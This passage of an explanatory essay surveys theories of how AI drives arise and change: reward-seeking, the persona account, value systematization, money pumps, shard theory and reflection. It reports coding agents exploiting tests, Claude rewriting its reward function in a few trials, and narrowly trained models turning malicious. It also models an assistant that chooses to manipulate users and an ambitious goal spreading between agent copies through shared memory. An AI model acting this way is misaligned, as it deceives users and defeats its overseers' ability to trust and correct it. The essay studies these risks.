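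He also thinks people misread the evidence from coding agents. An agent that plants answers has found an unintended way to complete the task, which is different from trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment that led the company's model Claude step by step toward rewriting its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This result gives his view some support, but the experiment dates from 2024, and models have become far more capable since.

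A comment on Turner's follow-up takes a position between the two, suggesting that OpenAI's o3 has something like a drive to "solve the task" and will try tricks that training never directly rewarded. Such a model might never tamper with its reward function, but what it counts as solving the task would be closer to what earns reward than to what the user intended. Later models with a stronger version of this drive could pose many of the dangers of a reward-seeker without caring about reward itself. Critics also point out that a simple training procedure can produce a system that does its own planning, and nothing prevents that planning from aiming at reward.

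Turner's account predicts that a more capable coding agent would get better at serving the drives it already had and would resist replacing them with a drive toward reward. How well this prediction holds depends on which drives the early stages of training produced.

### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, proposes another account of where an assistant's drives come from. A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text. To continue a story about two colleagues competing for a job, it has to model what each of them wants. It therefore learns to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas. On this account, later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and the system's behaviour mostly follows from that character's traits.

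According to this account, the effect of a training example depends on what kind of character would behave that way. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it began to express a desire to harm people, although nobody had rewarded it for such statements. Someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is probably malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more likely. When the researchers changed the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, the model wrote the same kind of code without becoming malicious in general, since a helpful person would also write it if asked.

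This technique, called inoculation prompting, fits both accounts. In the behavioural selection model, an instruction to exploit the tests lets an agent that simply follows instructions score as well as a fitness-seeker, so training no longer favours the fitness-seeker. In the persona account, the instruction changes what exploiting the tests implies about the Assistant's character. The harm from unrequested insecure code is easier to explain with personas. Wanting to harm people earned the model no extra reward, so fitness alone gives no reason to expect it.

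Studies of models' internal activity also support the persona account. Researchers studied a version of GPT‑4o that had become malicious through narrow training. They found that the pattern of activity that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour also appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues caution that what a model learned from text may be easier to interpret than what it learned in later training, which would bias such evidence in favour of their account.

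They are unsure how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant explains. A system that developers reward for keeping users engaged might learn to change persona whenever a user's interest flags. It would then have a drive for engagement that none of its personas shared. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a text in which the user tossed a coin to decide the model's next task and reported the result. The model wrote "heads", which led to a task it liked, 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. The version from before its assistant training usually gave the two outcomes about even odds. The model's preferences had therefore affected the user's lines as well as the Assistant's.

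The persona account's predictions for more capable models depend on how those models become capable. If later training mostly draws out abilities that a model already has, a more capable assistant should still have recognisably human drives, and its dangerous ones should look like ambition or resentment. If developers greatly extend later training, the model has more opportunity to acquire goals that belong to no character. We know this can happen in principle because networks that began with random weights have learned superhuman chess through reward alone. Marks and colleagues report that their account did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when developers extended this training substantially, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

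### Drives that spread after training

The behavioural selection model also leaves out how reflection changes an AI's drives, though Mallen concedes that reflection "might be the dominant cause" of its motivations. It doesn't cover how motivations spread from one AI to another either. Evolution gave people a desire for status, but culture strongly influences whether they seek it through prestigious titles or followers on social media. Mallen expects culture to shape AIs' motivations in a similar way once they are coherent enough to sustain one, especially if they can remember, communicate and keep learning.

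Redwood Research describes how an ambitious goal could spread between copies of an agent. One copy adopts the goal, perhaps by accident or because someone has given it an unusually ambitious task. It writes the goal into a shared memory file, and other copies read the file and adopt it too. A long-term goal has an advantage here because it gives the agent a reason to recruit other copies, while wanting only a high reward for the current task does not.

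A rare event could be enough to start the process. If one session in 100,000 produced such a goal, and sessions were independent, the chance of at least one among 200,000 sessions would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{200{,}000} \approx 0.86$$

Most such goals might go nowhere, so the danger would depend mainly on how readily other copies adopted them.

Small experiments show that groups of language models can develop shared practices. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) let three agents send messages and use a shared store of text that gradually decayed. The agents remembered nothing from one turn to the next, yet they cooperated, worked out ways to manage the store and produced increasingly complex texts. *TerraLingua* (2026) finds that culture accumulates among such agents only under certain conditions, such as when earlier agents' work stays available to later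 ones. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents propose rules in ordinary language, learn from one another's results and vote on a rule that guides the whole group. This process reproduces the variation, selection and retention of biological evolution without changing the models' weights.

However, agents can share practices without sharing drives, and current models may not hold values reliably. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave agents value profiles based on an international survey and had them talk to each other. In nearly half the cases, the agents failed to show their assigned values within the first two conversations, before discussion had much chance to change them. A researcher who looked only at the end of such an experiment could mistake this failure for cultural change.

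The culture of Jones and Hauert's agents existed only in their shared text, so deleting the text would have removed it. Such a culture could last longer if developers trained later models on what earlier ones had written. To some extent they already do, because training text now includes writing by and about chatbots. Marks and colleagues think this material influences the characters that current assistants play.

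## How can the balance among an AI's drives shift as it becomes more capable?

An AI's behaviour depends on the drives it acquired in training, the options it has, and the concepts it uses to describe those options. The options and concepts change as the AI becomes more capable, and it may also come under pressure to make its drives consistent with one another. Any of these can alter which drive has the most influence, even if the AI never decides to change itself.

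### New options

Consider an assistant with two drives, one for approval and one for success at its tasks. The numbers here are only an illustration. The assistant scores each option by adding its approval $A$ and its task success $T$, with a weight of 0.3 on approval and 0.7 on task success:

$$S = 0.3A + 0.7T$$

These weights measure how much each drive counts in a decision. They are different from a neural network's parameters, which are also called weights.

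At first the assistant can do honest work or flatter the user. It prefers honest work, which scores 8.0, to flattery, which scores 6.5. The developers then build a more capable assistant with the same drives, weighted the same way. The new assistant can do better work, but it also understands people well enough to manipulate them.

| Option | Approval | Task success | Score | Score if approval stops counting above 10 |
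|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Flattery | 10 | 5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Better work | 10 | 12 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Manipulation | 100 | 4 | 32.8 | 5.8 |

The more capable assistant chooses manipulation. Approval still has less than half the weight of task success, but it now decides the outcome because manipulation produces so much of it. The assistant doesn't care more about approval than it did before, although an observer might conclude that it does. Making the drive weaker wouldn't help much, because with these numbers the assistant chooses better work only if the weight on approval is below about 0.08.

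In the last column, the drive for approval saturates, so beyond some point more approval adds nothing to the score. Thirst works this way, because a person who has drunk enough water doesn't want more. An assistant whose drive for approval saturates at 10 gives manipulation a score of only 5.8, so it does the better work instead.

The original assistant's behaviour would not show which kind of drive it had. Its options never offered more than 10 points of approval, so both versions would have made the same choices and earned the same reward. Predicting what the successor would do requires knowing the shape of each drive as well as its exact weight. The shape is how the drive's contribution grows as the system gets more of what it seeks, including at levels the system has never reached.

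Drives can affect choices in many ways. Suppose approval counts in proportion to its square root, scaled so that 10 points still count as 10. Then 100 points count as about 32, and manipulation scores 12.3, still slightly more than better work. So even when a drive has diminishing returns, the outcome depends on how quickly they diminish. A drive might also act as a minimum requirement. An assistant that rejected any option with task success below 5 would never manipulate anyone, however much approval it could gain.

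Even a saturating drive can leave some reason to manipulate, because the system may want to be more certain of satisfying it. Suppose better work pleases the user 95% of the time and manipulation 99.9% of the time, and a displeased user gives no approval at all. Manipulation then gains about 0.15 points on average from approval but loses 5.6 from task success, so the assistant still does the work. But if task success also saturated, at 4 points, both options would score the same on that drive, and the slightly higher chance of approval would lead the assistant to manipulate.

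### New concepts

A drive toward something in the world depends on how the system describes the world. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) asks what an agent should do when it replaces that description, which he calls an ontology, with a better one. A utility function that refers to things in the old ontology may have no clear meaning in the new one, and the agent can't plan until it resolves this problem, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

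His worked example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. Its goal is to stand on the square at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. Its utility function gives a number to each of four squares, but it now needs one for each of five.

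De Blanc's solution is to translate. For each new state $s$, a translation $\phi$ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state $o$. The agent can then value the new state by averaging the old utilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_o \phi(o \mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(o)$$

He looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. If the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts there what a step to the right would do and translates the answer back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also agree. A simple search program, run ten times from random starting points, found a translation that matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one. It matched the new middle square about equally with the two old middle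 squares. The agent therefore goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

The result is less obvious with a slightly richer goal. Suppose the four old squares were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. The same translation values the five new ones at about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, but a designer who wanted the agent to value every step equally would have chosen 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. We can't tell from the old utility function which is right, because it was defined only for a corridor with four squares. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones.

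He also considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when the agent's picture of the world changes. He rejects this because the reward is only a proxy for what people want to happen, and the agent might manipulate it.

A similar problem could arise with the assistant's drive for approval. A simple assistant might have one rough concept of a pleased user, which covers a user who says thanks, a user who feels good for a moment and a user who would still be glad of the answer a year later. These usually occurred together in its training. A more capable assistant can tell them apart, and its drive then has to attach to one of them or to some mixture. The assistant may become franker if the drive attaches to the user's later judgement, or a better flatterer if it attaches to the momentary feeling.

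A neural network that learns gradually might never have the sudden crisis de Blanc describes, because it could keep most of its old concepts and extend its drives a little at a time. People who learn quantum mechanics don't stop caring about their friends on discovering that friends are not basic objects in physics. They keep their everyday concepts and use the new ones where they help. Even with gradual learning, though, the assistant's drive for approval would still have to extend in one direction or another.

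### From many values to a few

In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes that a system's values, which he defines as its terminal goals, may also change because the system comes to see them as special cases of something simpler and broader. He calls this value systematization.

Ngo compares the way an agent systematizes its values with progress in science. Physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. People before Darwin had noticed that organisms suited their surroundings, but their idea of this was vague and partly theological. Evolutionary theory explained the observation and changed what it meant for an organism to be fit. Ngo thinks a new value can change old ones in the same way. Scientists balance a theory's simplicity against how well it matches the data. An agent systematizing its values also weighs simplicity,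 but against keeping the values it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism.

The comparison between an agent's values and scientific theories has a weakness. Scientists can discover that a theory is too simple when its predictions fail, but an agent that adopts too simple a value can judge it only by its old values, which it is in the process of giving up.

Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but end up treating most of those intuitions as means to welfare. They get clear answers where ordinary morality gives none, but they have to accept some conclusions most people find repugnant. More modest examples include someone whose separate worries about rivers, forests and animals become a general commitment to the environment, and a child who loves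 winning games and grows up wanting large achievements.

The outcome for an AI depends on which values it combines. Ngo expects early training to leave a mixture that includes obedience and honesty but also curiosity, a liking for new tools and a wish to appear trustworthy. An AI might see curiosity and the liking for tools as parts of a desire for power over the world. It might combine appearing trustworthy with forming emotional bonds and end up wanting influence over people. Or it might combine human morality with a habit of cooperating with other AIs and become benevolent toward agents in general. All of these outcomes are simpler and broader than the values the AI started with, so the theory doesn't predict which one will develop.

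Ngo thinks ordinary training could drive the process. Neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency because it helps a system handle new tasks. In grokking, a network that has stopped improving on its training examples suddenly becomes much better at new ones after much more training. The usual explanation is that the network has found a simpler, more general solution. Ngo sums up his idea most briefly as "grokking values". Other factors favor conservatism, since training alters a network only a little at a time and developers have reason to prefer systems that don't change abruptly.

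A small change inside the network might still matter a great deal. Suppose an assistant that valued honesty for its own sake comes to value it only because honest assistants gain influence. It still tells the truth in almost every conversation, so its developers see no difference until a lie would gain it more influence. Ngo adds that a new situation might also trigger the change. He compares this to a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

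Simplicity can also make values narrower. If developers train an AI that wants resources in a setting where money is the only resource, a desire for money earns just as much reward. That desire may replace the broader one if it is simpler. Ngo calls this value concretization. It could make an AI safer. For example, one that behaves well only as a step toward a distant goal might keep the good behaviour but lose the goal, because the goal rarely affects what it does. Redwood Research similarly argues that a schemer's extra reasoning may disappear during training.

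Predicting which way a system would go requires a measure of simplicity, and Ngo doesn't have one that satisfies him. How simple a value is depends on the concepts a system already uses, so learning new concepts changes which values are simple for it. A simple value may also require very complicated plans. For these reasons, he doubts that an AI would end up wanting something as pointless as a particular arrangement of molecules. Even a superintelligence would have concepts at many levels, and "power" would probably be fairly simple for it. He thinks "human flourishing" might be almost as simple.

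### The argument from money pumps

An older argument holds that inconsistent preferences harm an agent whatever it wants. Omohundro relied on a version of this argument when he predicted that his robot would settle on one utility function. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes how a trader could exploit it. The agent starts with A, swaps it for C, then swaps C for B. The trader offers A back for a small fee, and the agent pays because it prefers A to B. The agent has A again but less money, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

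Gustafsson uses arguments of this kind to defend four axioms that together imply expected utility theory. Completeness requires an agent to be able to compare any two options. Transitivity rules out cycles like the one above. Independence requires a preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Continuity excludes outcomes so good or bad that even a tiny chance of them outweighs everything else. He finds the arguments for the first three compelling, but his argument for continuity is only close to a money pump.

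Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, argue that some money pumps work even on agents with foresight, who might be expected to see where the trades lead and refuse the first one. Suppose the agent owns A, and the trader announces three offers in advance. The agent can first pay a dollar to keep A and end the trading. If it declines, it can swap A for B and end the trading. If it declines again, it can swap A for C.

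The agent reasons backward from the last offer, which it would accept because it prefers C to A. Declining the middle offer would therefore leave it with C, and since it prefers B to C, it would accept the middle offer and take B. Declining the first offer would therefore leave it with B. The agent prefers A to B even at the cost of a dollar, so it pays, although it could have kept A for free by declining all three offers.

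An agent could escape a money pump by deciding at the start to decline every trade and then keeping to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because it applies to each action separately and not to a whole series of them. It also questions whether being exploitable proves an agent irrational. For predicting an AI's behavior, whether rationality requires resoluteness matters less than whether training produces it. A system that reliably kept to its plans could have cyclic preferences and never lose money through them.

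Another objection, made in the LessWrong forum post *A confusion about preference orderings*, is that the argument works only if the agent's past trades don't affect what it now prefers. Someone who swaps an Italian meal for a Thai one, then a Thai meal for a Mexican one, and later pays to go back to Italian food may like variety. An observer who records only the type of food would see a cycle, even though the person is getting what they want.

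The argument holds even without a trader who exploits the agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how some kinds of preference can lead people through a series of decisions that serves their lasting concerns very badly. An assistant might make a report franker on Monday, soften it to please the client on Tuesday and make it frank again on Wednesday, spending three days on a report it could have left alone. If its developers reward finished work, training would penalise this wavering.

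That gives some reason to expect systems trained on long tasks to behave more consistently, and researchers can measure whether they do. But we can't infer from this which drive would prevail, just as we can't infer which preference Omohundro's robot would change, since reversing any one of the three would break the cycle. The assistant could also stop wavering without changing either drive, by adopting a rule that Monday's version always stands.

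### Drives that bargain

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022, describes a mind that can act sensibly without a single goal. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarizes the theory. When someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. After enough such moments, the person has a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, in this case around friends. The theory holds that human values are collections of shards. Turner applies the same idea to machines in his account of the robot that learns to clear rubbish.

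Several shards are often active at once, and Pope and Turner describe them as combining through a kind of bidding, in which each shard adds support to plans that would have led to its reward in the past. A baby that turned toward its juice, then toward a friendly adult, then back toward the juice would get neither, so learning discourages this switching. The baby learns to make coherent plans but still wants both the juice and the company.

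*Shard Theory*, a page on the Alignment Forum, adds that shards in a large network could be sophisticated enough to model as negotiating with one another. This might explain why people act against their better judgement, and why moral reflection changes their values. Suppose someone who has always followed rules such as "don't steal" has to choose between charities. The rules offer little help, so the person considers utilitarianism. But utilitarianism would also apply to theft, where the old values already guide behaviour. Shard theorists expect the old values to resist being displaced, so the person looks for cases in which the new principle conflicts with them, then modifies it, limits it to choices about charity or rejects it.

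Ngo considers this picture broadly compatible with his own but thinks its supporters find it too reassuring. Negotiations can produce coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power, even though those shards took part. For example, a person who once valued honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start to lie whenever lying is useful.

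The two accounts make different predictions about the assistant. If its drives bargain and the drive for task success can block any plan that damages the work, the drive for approval might affect only the wording of its answers, and manipulation would never be an option. If the drives add up instead, the assistant chooses manipulation. Shard theory would need to specify how much power each drive has in the bargaining and how that changes with capability, which it doesn't yet do. It begins with simple reflexes and ends with sophisticated negotiators, and Turner has acknowledged a substantial gap between the two.

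### Why should conflict between values need repair?

Several readers of Ngo's post questioned whether a mind would have any reason to systematize its values. Thane Ruthenis asked why an agent that values three things for their own sake would rewrite itself to value a fourth, even if the fourth were a simple principle that summarized the others. Ruthenis argued that the agent would use the principle only as a shortcut and keep checking it against the three things it valued. Ruthenis thinks people drift toward abstract values because they forget that such principles began as shortcuts, which an ideal agent wouldn't do.

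Another reader asked why a conflict between values is a problem, since people often go with whichever feels stronger at the time. In Ruthenis's mathematical description, an agent with two utility functions can maximise their sum, $u_1 + u_2$. Someone torn between two moral rules may hesitate, but eventually one consideration outweighs the other and the person acts.

Ngo replied that the sum hides the difficulty. People who live by moral rules often cannot say what counts as lying, or why it would be right to pull a lever that diverts a trolley toward one person but wrong to push someone in front of it. Their values give no definite answer in such cases. Treating the rules as utility functions still leaves the exact numbers to be chosen, and since two rules rarely clash, those numbers have little effect on ordinary behaviour but a great effect on the hard cases. He expects highly capable minds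 to notice and correct the parts of their thinking that don't make sense. This assumes what the reader's question was meant to challenge, because a mind might regard its conflicting values as perfectly sensible. But Ngo's point about rare cases is strong, and it matters for AI because a more capable system will meet more situations that its training never covered, where its old values may not determine what to do.

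A system could fill such gaps without becoming simpler. One reply suggested adding exceptions, so that different rules take priority in different situations. People often do this as they become expert at a skill. A strong chess player's principles, for example, become finer and gain more exceptions with experience. Someone answered that chess players can do this because they all know the overall aim is to win, and nobody has given moral rules such an aim.

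In the longest exchange, Ruthenis imagined someone who wants one particular gear in a machine to keep turning, and argued that learning what the rest of the machine does shouldn't change that wish. Ngo answered that if the gear repaired itself by replacing its atoms, it would become unclear which gear the wish was about. It might be much simpler for the person to care about "the gear that moves the piston", and they would then accept a replacement. Ruthenis thought this person would be discovering what they had wanted all along, and said that Ngo was confusing changes in values with crises over concepts. The distinction is hard to apply to a trained network, which may have had no definite preference to discover.

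Ngo eventually argued that an agent will systematize its values to the extent that it prefers simplicity, or to the extent that its picture of the world is incomplete and it wants clear preferences across a wide range of situations. Ruthenis thought the first condition would be hard to meet, because the preference for simplicity would have to be strong enough to override the values the agent was simplifying, and having no values at all would be simplest.

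Other readers doubted the human evidence. One said that many people who call themselves committed utilitarians seem to have a confused verbal part that conflicts with their other motives and sometimes suppresses them. Another compared an abstract principle to a map. A person may follow the map, but their real values remain, and they will probably feel bad when the two conflict. If these readers are right, a system that announces one master value may still have all its old drives.

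Ngo had already said in the same discussion that some people systematize their values far more than others of similar intelligence. This variation also counts against a simple link between systematization and capability. He did not claim that complete systematization was desirable, and said that finding the right amount would require a theory of cognition and morality that we don't have. He notes that people feel a strong urge to systematize their morality but hardly any to systematize their taste in food. He expects early advanced AIs to systematize less than people do, because they have more memory and data and so need simplicity less.

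Ruthenis also suggested a more limited kind of simplification, in which an agent drops a drive that its other drives always outweigh. This saves effort without changing what the agent does. But whether a drive is always outweighed depends on the options available. When the assistant could choose only between honest work and flattery, it would have chosen honest work with or without its drive for approval. If training had removed the drive at that stage, the more capable assistant would have done the better work instead of manipulating, as it would with the drive still in place.

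## What happens when an AI judges its own goals?

An AI that can examine its drives may want to keep some and get rid of others. It then needs a standard to judge them by, and theorists disagree about where that standard would come from. Soares and Yudkowsky expect an AI to judge its goals by the goals it already has, so an AI with bad goals would probably still have bad goals after reflecting. Others expect good reasoning to lead very different minds toward the same good values.

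### Preferences about preferences

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires to do things from desires about one's own desires. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) gives the examples of Mary, who wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't want to, and a sociopath who reads about the psychology of altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. Both have second-order preferences, meaning preferences about their own preferences.

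Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. A novelist writing about gambling might want to feel a gambler's craving but not want to place a bet. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, uses Frankfurt's term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Lecture notes from MIT explain this with two drug addicts. One craves the drug but doesn't want the craving to move him to act. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have conflicting desires about the drug but doesn't care which of them he acts on.

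The assistant with a drive to help and a drive for approval could resemble either addict. If it wants its drive to help to prevail, it has a reason to weaken its drive for approval when it gets the chance. If it is a wanton, it doesn't care which drive prevails and has no such reason.

An AI would also need to know what its drives are to change them in the way it wants. People are often wrong about theirs. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they had preferred that face.

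Language models have some knowledge of their own tendencies. Ward cites a model that researchers had trained to make risky decisions. The model could describe this tendency, although its training data never mentioned it. But a model's statements about its wishes are weak evidence. In 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky asked ChatGPT how it would like to be different, and it said it would like to remember past conversations better and have a better grasp of emotion. They give the answer little weight, because chatbots will also say that they are hungry.

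### Two meanings of reflective equilibrium

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the result of a method of justifying moral views. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, you start with the moral judgments you make when you are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain, then look for general principles that would explain them. Suppose you believe that lying is always wrong, but also that you should lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. You have to revise either the principle or the judgment, and you keep revising until your principles and judgments all agree.

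In the version of reflective equilibrium Rawls favoured, you also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from the sciences. Even your firmest convictions are only "provisional fixed points". Philosophers disagree about whether your starting judgments deserve any priority, and some think the method allows you to change your moral views completely. According to a Harvard University handout, Rawls did not assume that anyone would ever reach equilibrium, or that there was only one to reach.

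Writers on AI alignment apply the term "reflective equilibrium" to preferences. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine people adjusting their preferences, and their policies about which preferences to have, until the two fit together. They suggest building AI to pursue the values people would reach this way. Yudkowsky made a similar proposal in 2004, called "coherent extrapolated volition". In both proposals, people would still have reason to respect the equilibrium.

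The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses "reflective equilibrium" for any state in which an AI's core preferences no longer change, or change only slightly. An AI could reach that state by considering every argument about what is valuable, or by deleting any part of itself that still objected. Only the first would resemble Rawls's method. An AI in reflective equilibrium in this sense need not have reasoned well or be good.

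### Why better reasoning may not repair goals

Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI can judge its own goals only by the preferences it already has. Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to correct its goals once it understands that they differ from what its developers wanted. On Soares and Yudkowsky's view, it would also have to regard the difference as a mistake. Humans are in a similar position with evolution. People know that natural selection favoured spreading their genes, but hardly anyone concludes that they should spend their life donating sperm or eggs. Most would rather love a few children. They judge this using feelings that evolved, and those feelings don't include a wish to do what natural selection favoured.

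A false belief, by contrast, looks like a flaw by almost any standard. An AI that keeps making wrong predictions about biology experiments will be worse at curing diseases, and also worse at creating them. Decision theory has a general result of this kind. Suppose an agent can learn a fact $i$ for free before it chooses an action $a$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_i\left[\max_a EU(a \mid i)\right] \;\ge\; \max_a EU(a)$$

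The left side is the utility the agent expects if it learns the fact and then takes the best action, and the right side is the utility it expects if it chooses now. Learning the fact can't lower the agent's expected utility, because the agent could always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. This holds for every utility function, as long as the agent uses the information well and learning it has no harmful side effects.

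There is no matching result for goals. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When it reflects on this goal, it sees that having the goal leads to more giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants, so it endorses the goal. An ideal agent normally protects its goal from change for the same reason. We don't reason our way out of loving our families, and a very intelligent AI may likewise keep its goal. It may not get bored of cheesecakes either, since boredom is a human feeling that it may not have.

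So greater intelligence would improve the AI's understanding of baking but need not make it want anything else. Second-order preferences don't necessarily help. Soares and Yudkowsky expect training to make them as strange as the AI's other preferences. If they were strange in a different way, the AI's goals would shift somewhat as it became smarter. But an AI that doesn't care about people probably doesn't want to care about them either. If a drive that led it to inflame users' delusions conflicted with one that led it to make up facts, it would settle the conflict using its other drives, and none of those need resemble kindness.

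The argument applies equally to good goals. If an assistant wants to be honest and notices that it sometimes flatters people, its own standards give it a reason to stop. Soares and Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore depends on their separate claim that training is very unlikely to produce good goals.

The line between beliefs and goals is also less sharp than the cheesecake example suggests. Soares and Yudkowsky themselves note that decision theory can allow for uncertainty about one's own utility function. You might think you love orange juice, then try several brands and dislike most of them. We could say you had been wrong about what you wanted. Similarly, an assistant that wanted whatever was really good for its user would behave better as it learned more about people, because it has to find out what is good for them. For goals like this, correcting an AI's beliefs also corrects much of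 its behaviour. The assistant would still have to start with such a goal, because one that wanted only people's approval wouldn't acquire it by learning more about them.

### Curiosity replaced by a calculation

Reflection could also remove drives that people would want an AI to keep. Soares and Yudkowsky give the example of curiosity. Training might give an AI an urge to investigate unfamiliar things because this was often useful. Once the AI was capable enough to calculate how useful a piece of information would be, it might no longer need the urge.

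The calculation uses the difference between the two sides of the inequality above. Suppose the cheesecake-baking AI has two ovens and knows that one is broken, but not which. The working oven would produce 100 cheesecakes and the broken one none. If the AI chooses at random, it expects 50, and if it tests the ovens first, it gets 100. Testing is worthwhile if it reduces output by fewer than 50 cheesecakes. Finding out who designed the broken oven has no value if the answer wouldn't affect any decision. An AI that had replaced its curiosity with this calculation wouldn't want to know, though a curious mind still might.

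Most people would refuse to replace their curiosity, because they value it for its own sake. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that this attachment wasn't inevitable and that an AI might not share it. They think an AI could discard kindness in the same way. Even if developers managed to instil some humane goals, the AI might reflect on those goals and drop them in an afternoon.

The drive to bake cheesecakes protects itself while curiosity doesn't, because the AI uses cheesecakes as a standard when it decides what sort of AI to be, but treats curiosity only as a tool. If it valued discovery for its own sake, it would see the loss of curiosity as a drawback and might keep it. And if its interest in cheesecakes were only a reflex, it might discard that interest too. To predict which drives would survive reflection, we would need to know which of them the AI uses as standards, and its behaviour before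 it reflects may not reveal this.

Some people hope to make an AI good by deceiving it about its own goals. If it falsely believed that it wanted a wonderful future, it might edit itself to fit that belief. Soares and Yudkowsky consider this plan foolish, because an AI able to rebuild its goals so reliably would probably notice the deception.

### How the endpoint could depend on the start

Soares and Yudkowsky say they know several people who trace their adult philosophy to a single thought at about age six. These people are not sure they would have had the thought later if something had interrupted it. An AI just starting to change itself might be similarly sensitive to small accidents. Drug addiction is a darker example, in which each step can make the next more likely.

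Whether small differences grow depends on how an AI revises its drives. Two invented rules illustrate this, though neither describes a real system. Let $x$ be the share of an assistant's motivation that comes from its drive to help, and $1-x$ the share that comes from its drive for approval. The assistant reflects in rounds, and $x'$ is the value of $x$ after one round.

Under an amplifying rule, each drive receives support in proportion to its present share, so the stronger drive becomes stronger still:

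$$x' = \frac{x^2}{x^2 + (1-x)^2}$$

Under a balancing rule, the assistant prefers an even mixture and moves halfway toward it in each round:

$$x' = 0.5 + \frac{x - 0.5}{2}$$

Suppose two assistants start with shares of 0.51 and 0.49.

| Round | Amplifying, from 0.51 | Amplifying, from 0.49 | Balancing, from 0.51 | Balancing, from 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.51000 | 0.49000 |
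| 1 | 0.520 | 0.480 | 0.50500 | 0.49500 |
| 3 | 0.579 | 0.421 | 0.50125 | 0.49875 |
| 5 | 0.782 | 0.218 | 0.50031 | 0.49969 |
| 7 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.50008 | 0.49992 |

After seven rounds of the amplifying rule, one assistant cares almost entirely about helping and the other almost entirely about approval. Under the balancing rule, the initial gap of 0.02 shrinks to about 0.00016. Nobody knows which kind of rule a real AI would follow, or whether it would follow a simple rule at all.

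Amplification can help developers. An assistant that starts at 0.6 passes 0.96 after three rounds, so if developers could make the drive to help clearly stronger, they would not need to set the balance precisely. Balancing can weaken a good drive. An assistant that starts at 0.9 falls to about 0.503 after seven rounds and loses much of its original commitment to helping. Anyone who expects reflection to produce good values therefore has to argue both that different minds will converge and that they will converge on something good.

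### Would any rational mind discover morality?

Moral realists believe some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a mind with bad values may be missing moral truths it could discover. The philosopher Peter Singer defends a version of moral realism in the Future of Life Institute's *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018). He once thought moral judgments prescribed actions and were neither true nor false. He now thinks a few abstract moral principles are truths of reason, rather like those of mathematics. One of them, which he takes from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, is that one individual's interests matter no more than the similar interests of another.

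Singer accepts that evolution explains many of our moral reactions, such as condemning incest even in imagined cases where it harms nobody. But thinkers in many separate cultures have arrived at something like the principle that we should care equally about strangers, even though doing so would probably have made our ancestors less likely to survive and reproduce. Singer thinks the best explanation is that reason enabled these thinkers to see that the principle was true. Similarly, people evolved to solve practical problems and then discovered higher mathematics, which didn't help them survive. He concludes that rational aliens could discover the same moral truths. Lucas Perry, who interviewed him, suggests that perhaps a fully rational AI could too.

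But all the thinkers in Singer's evidence had human feelings and lived in human societies, so their agreement doesn't show what a very different mind would conclude. Singer is not certain of his view, and he separates seeing a moral truth from acting on it. He says some aliens might accept the argument for equal consideration and still eat us because they loved the taste.

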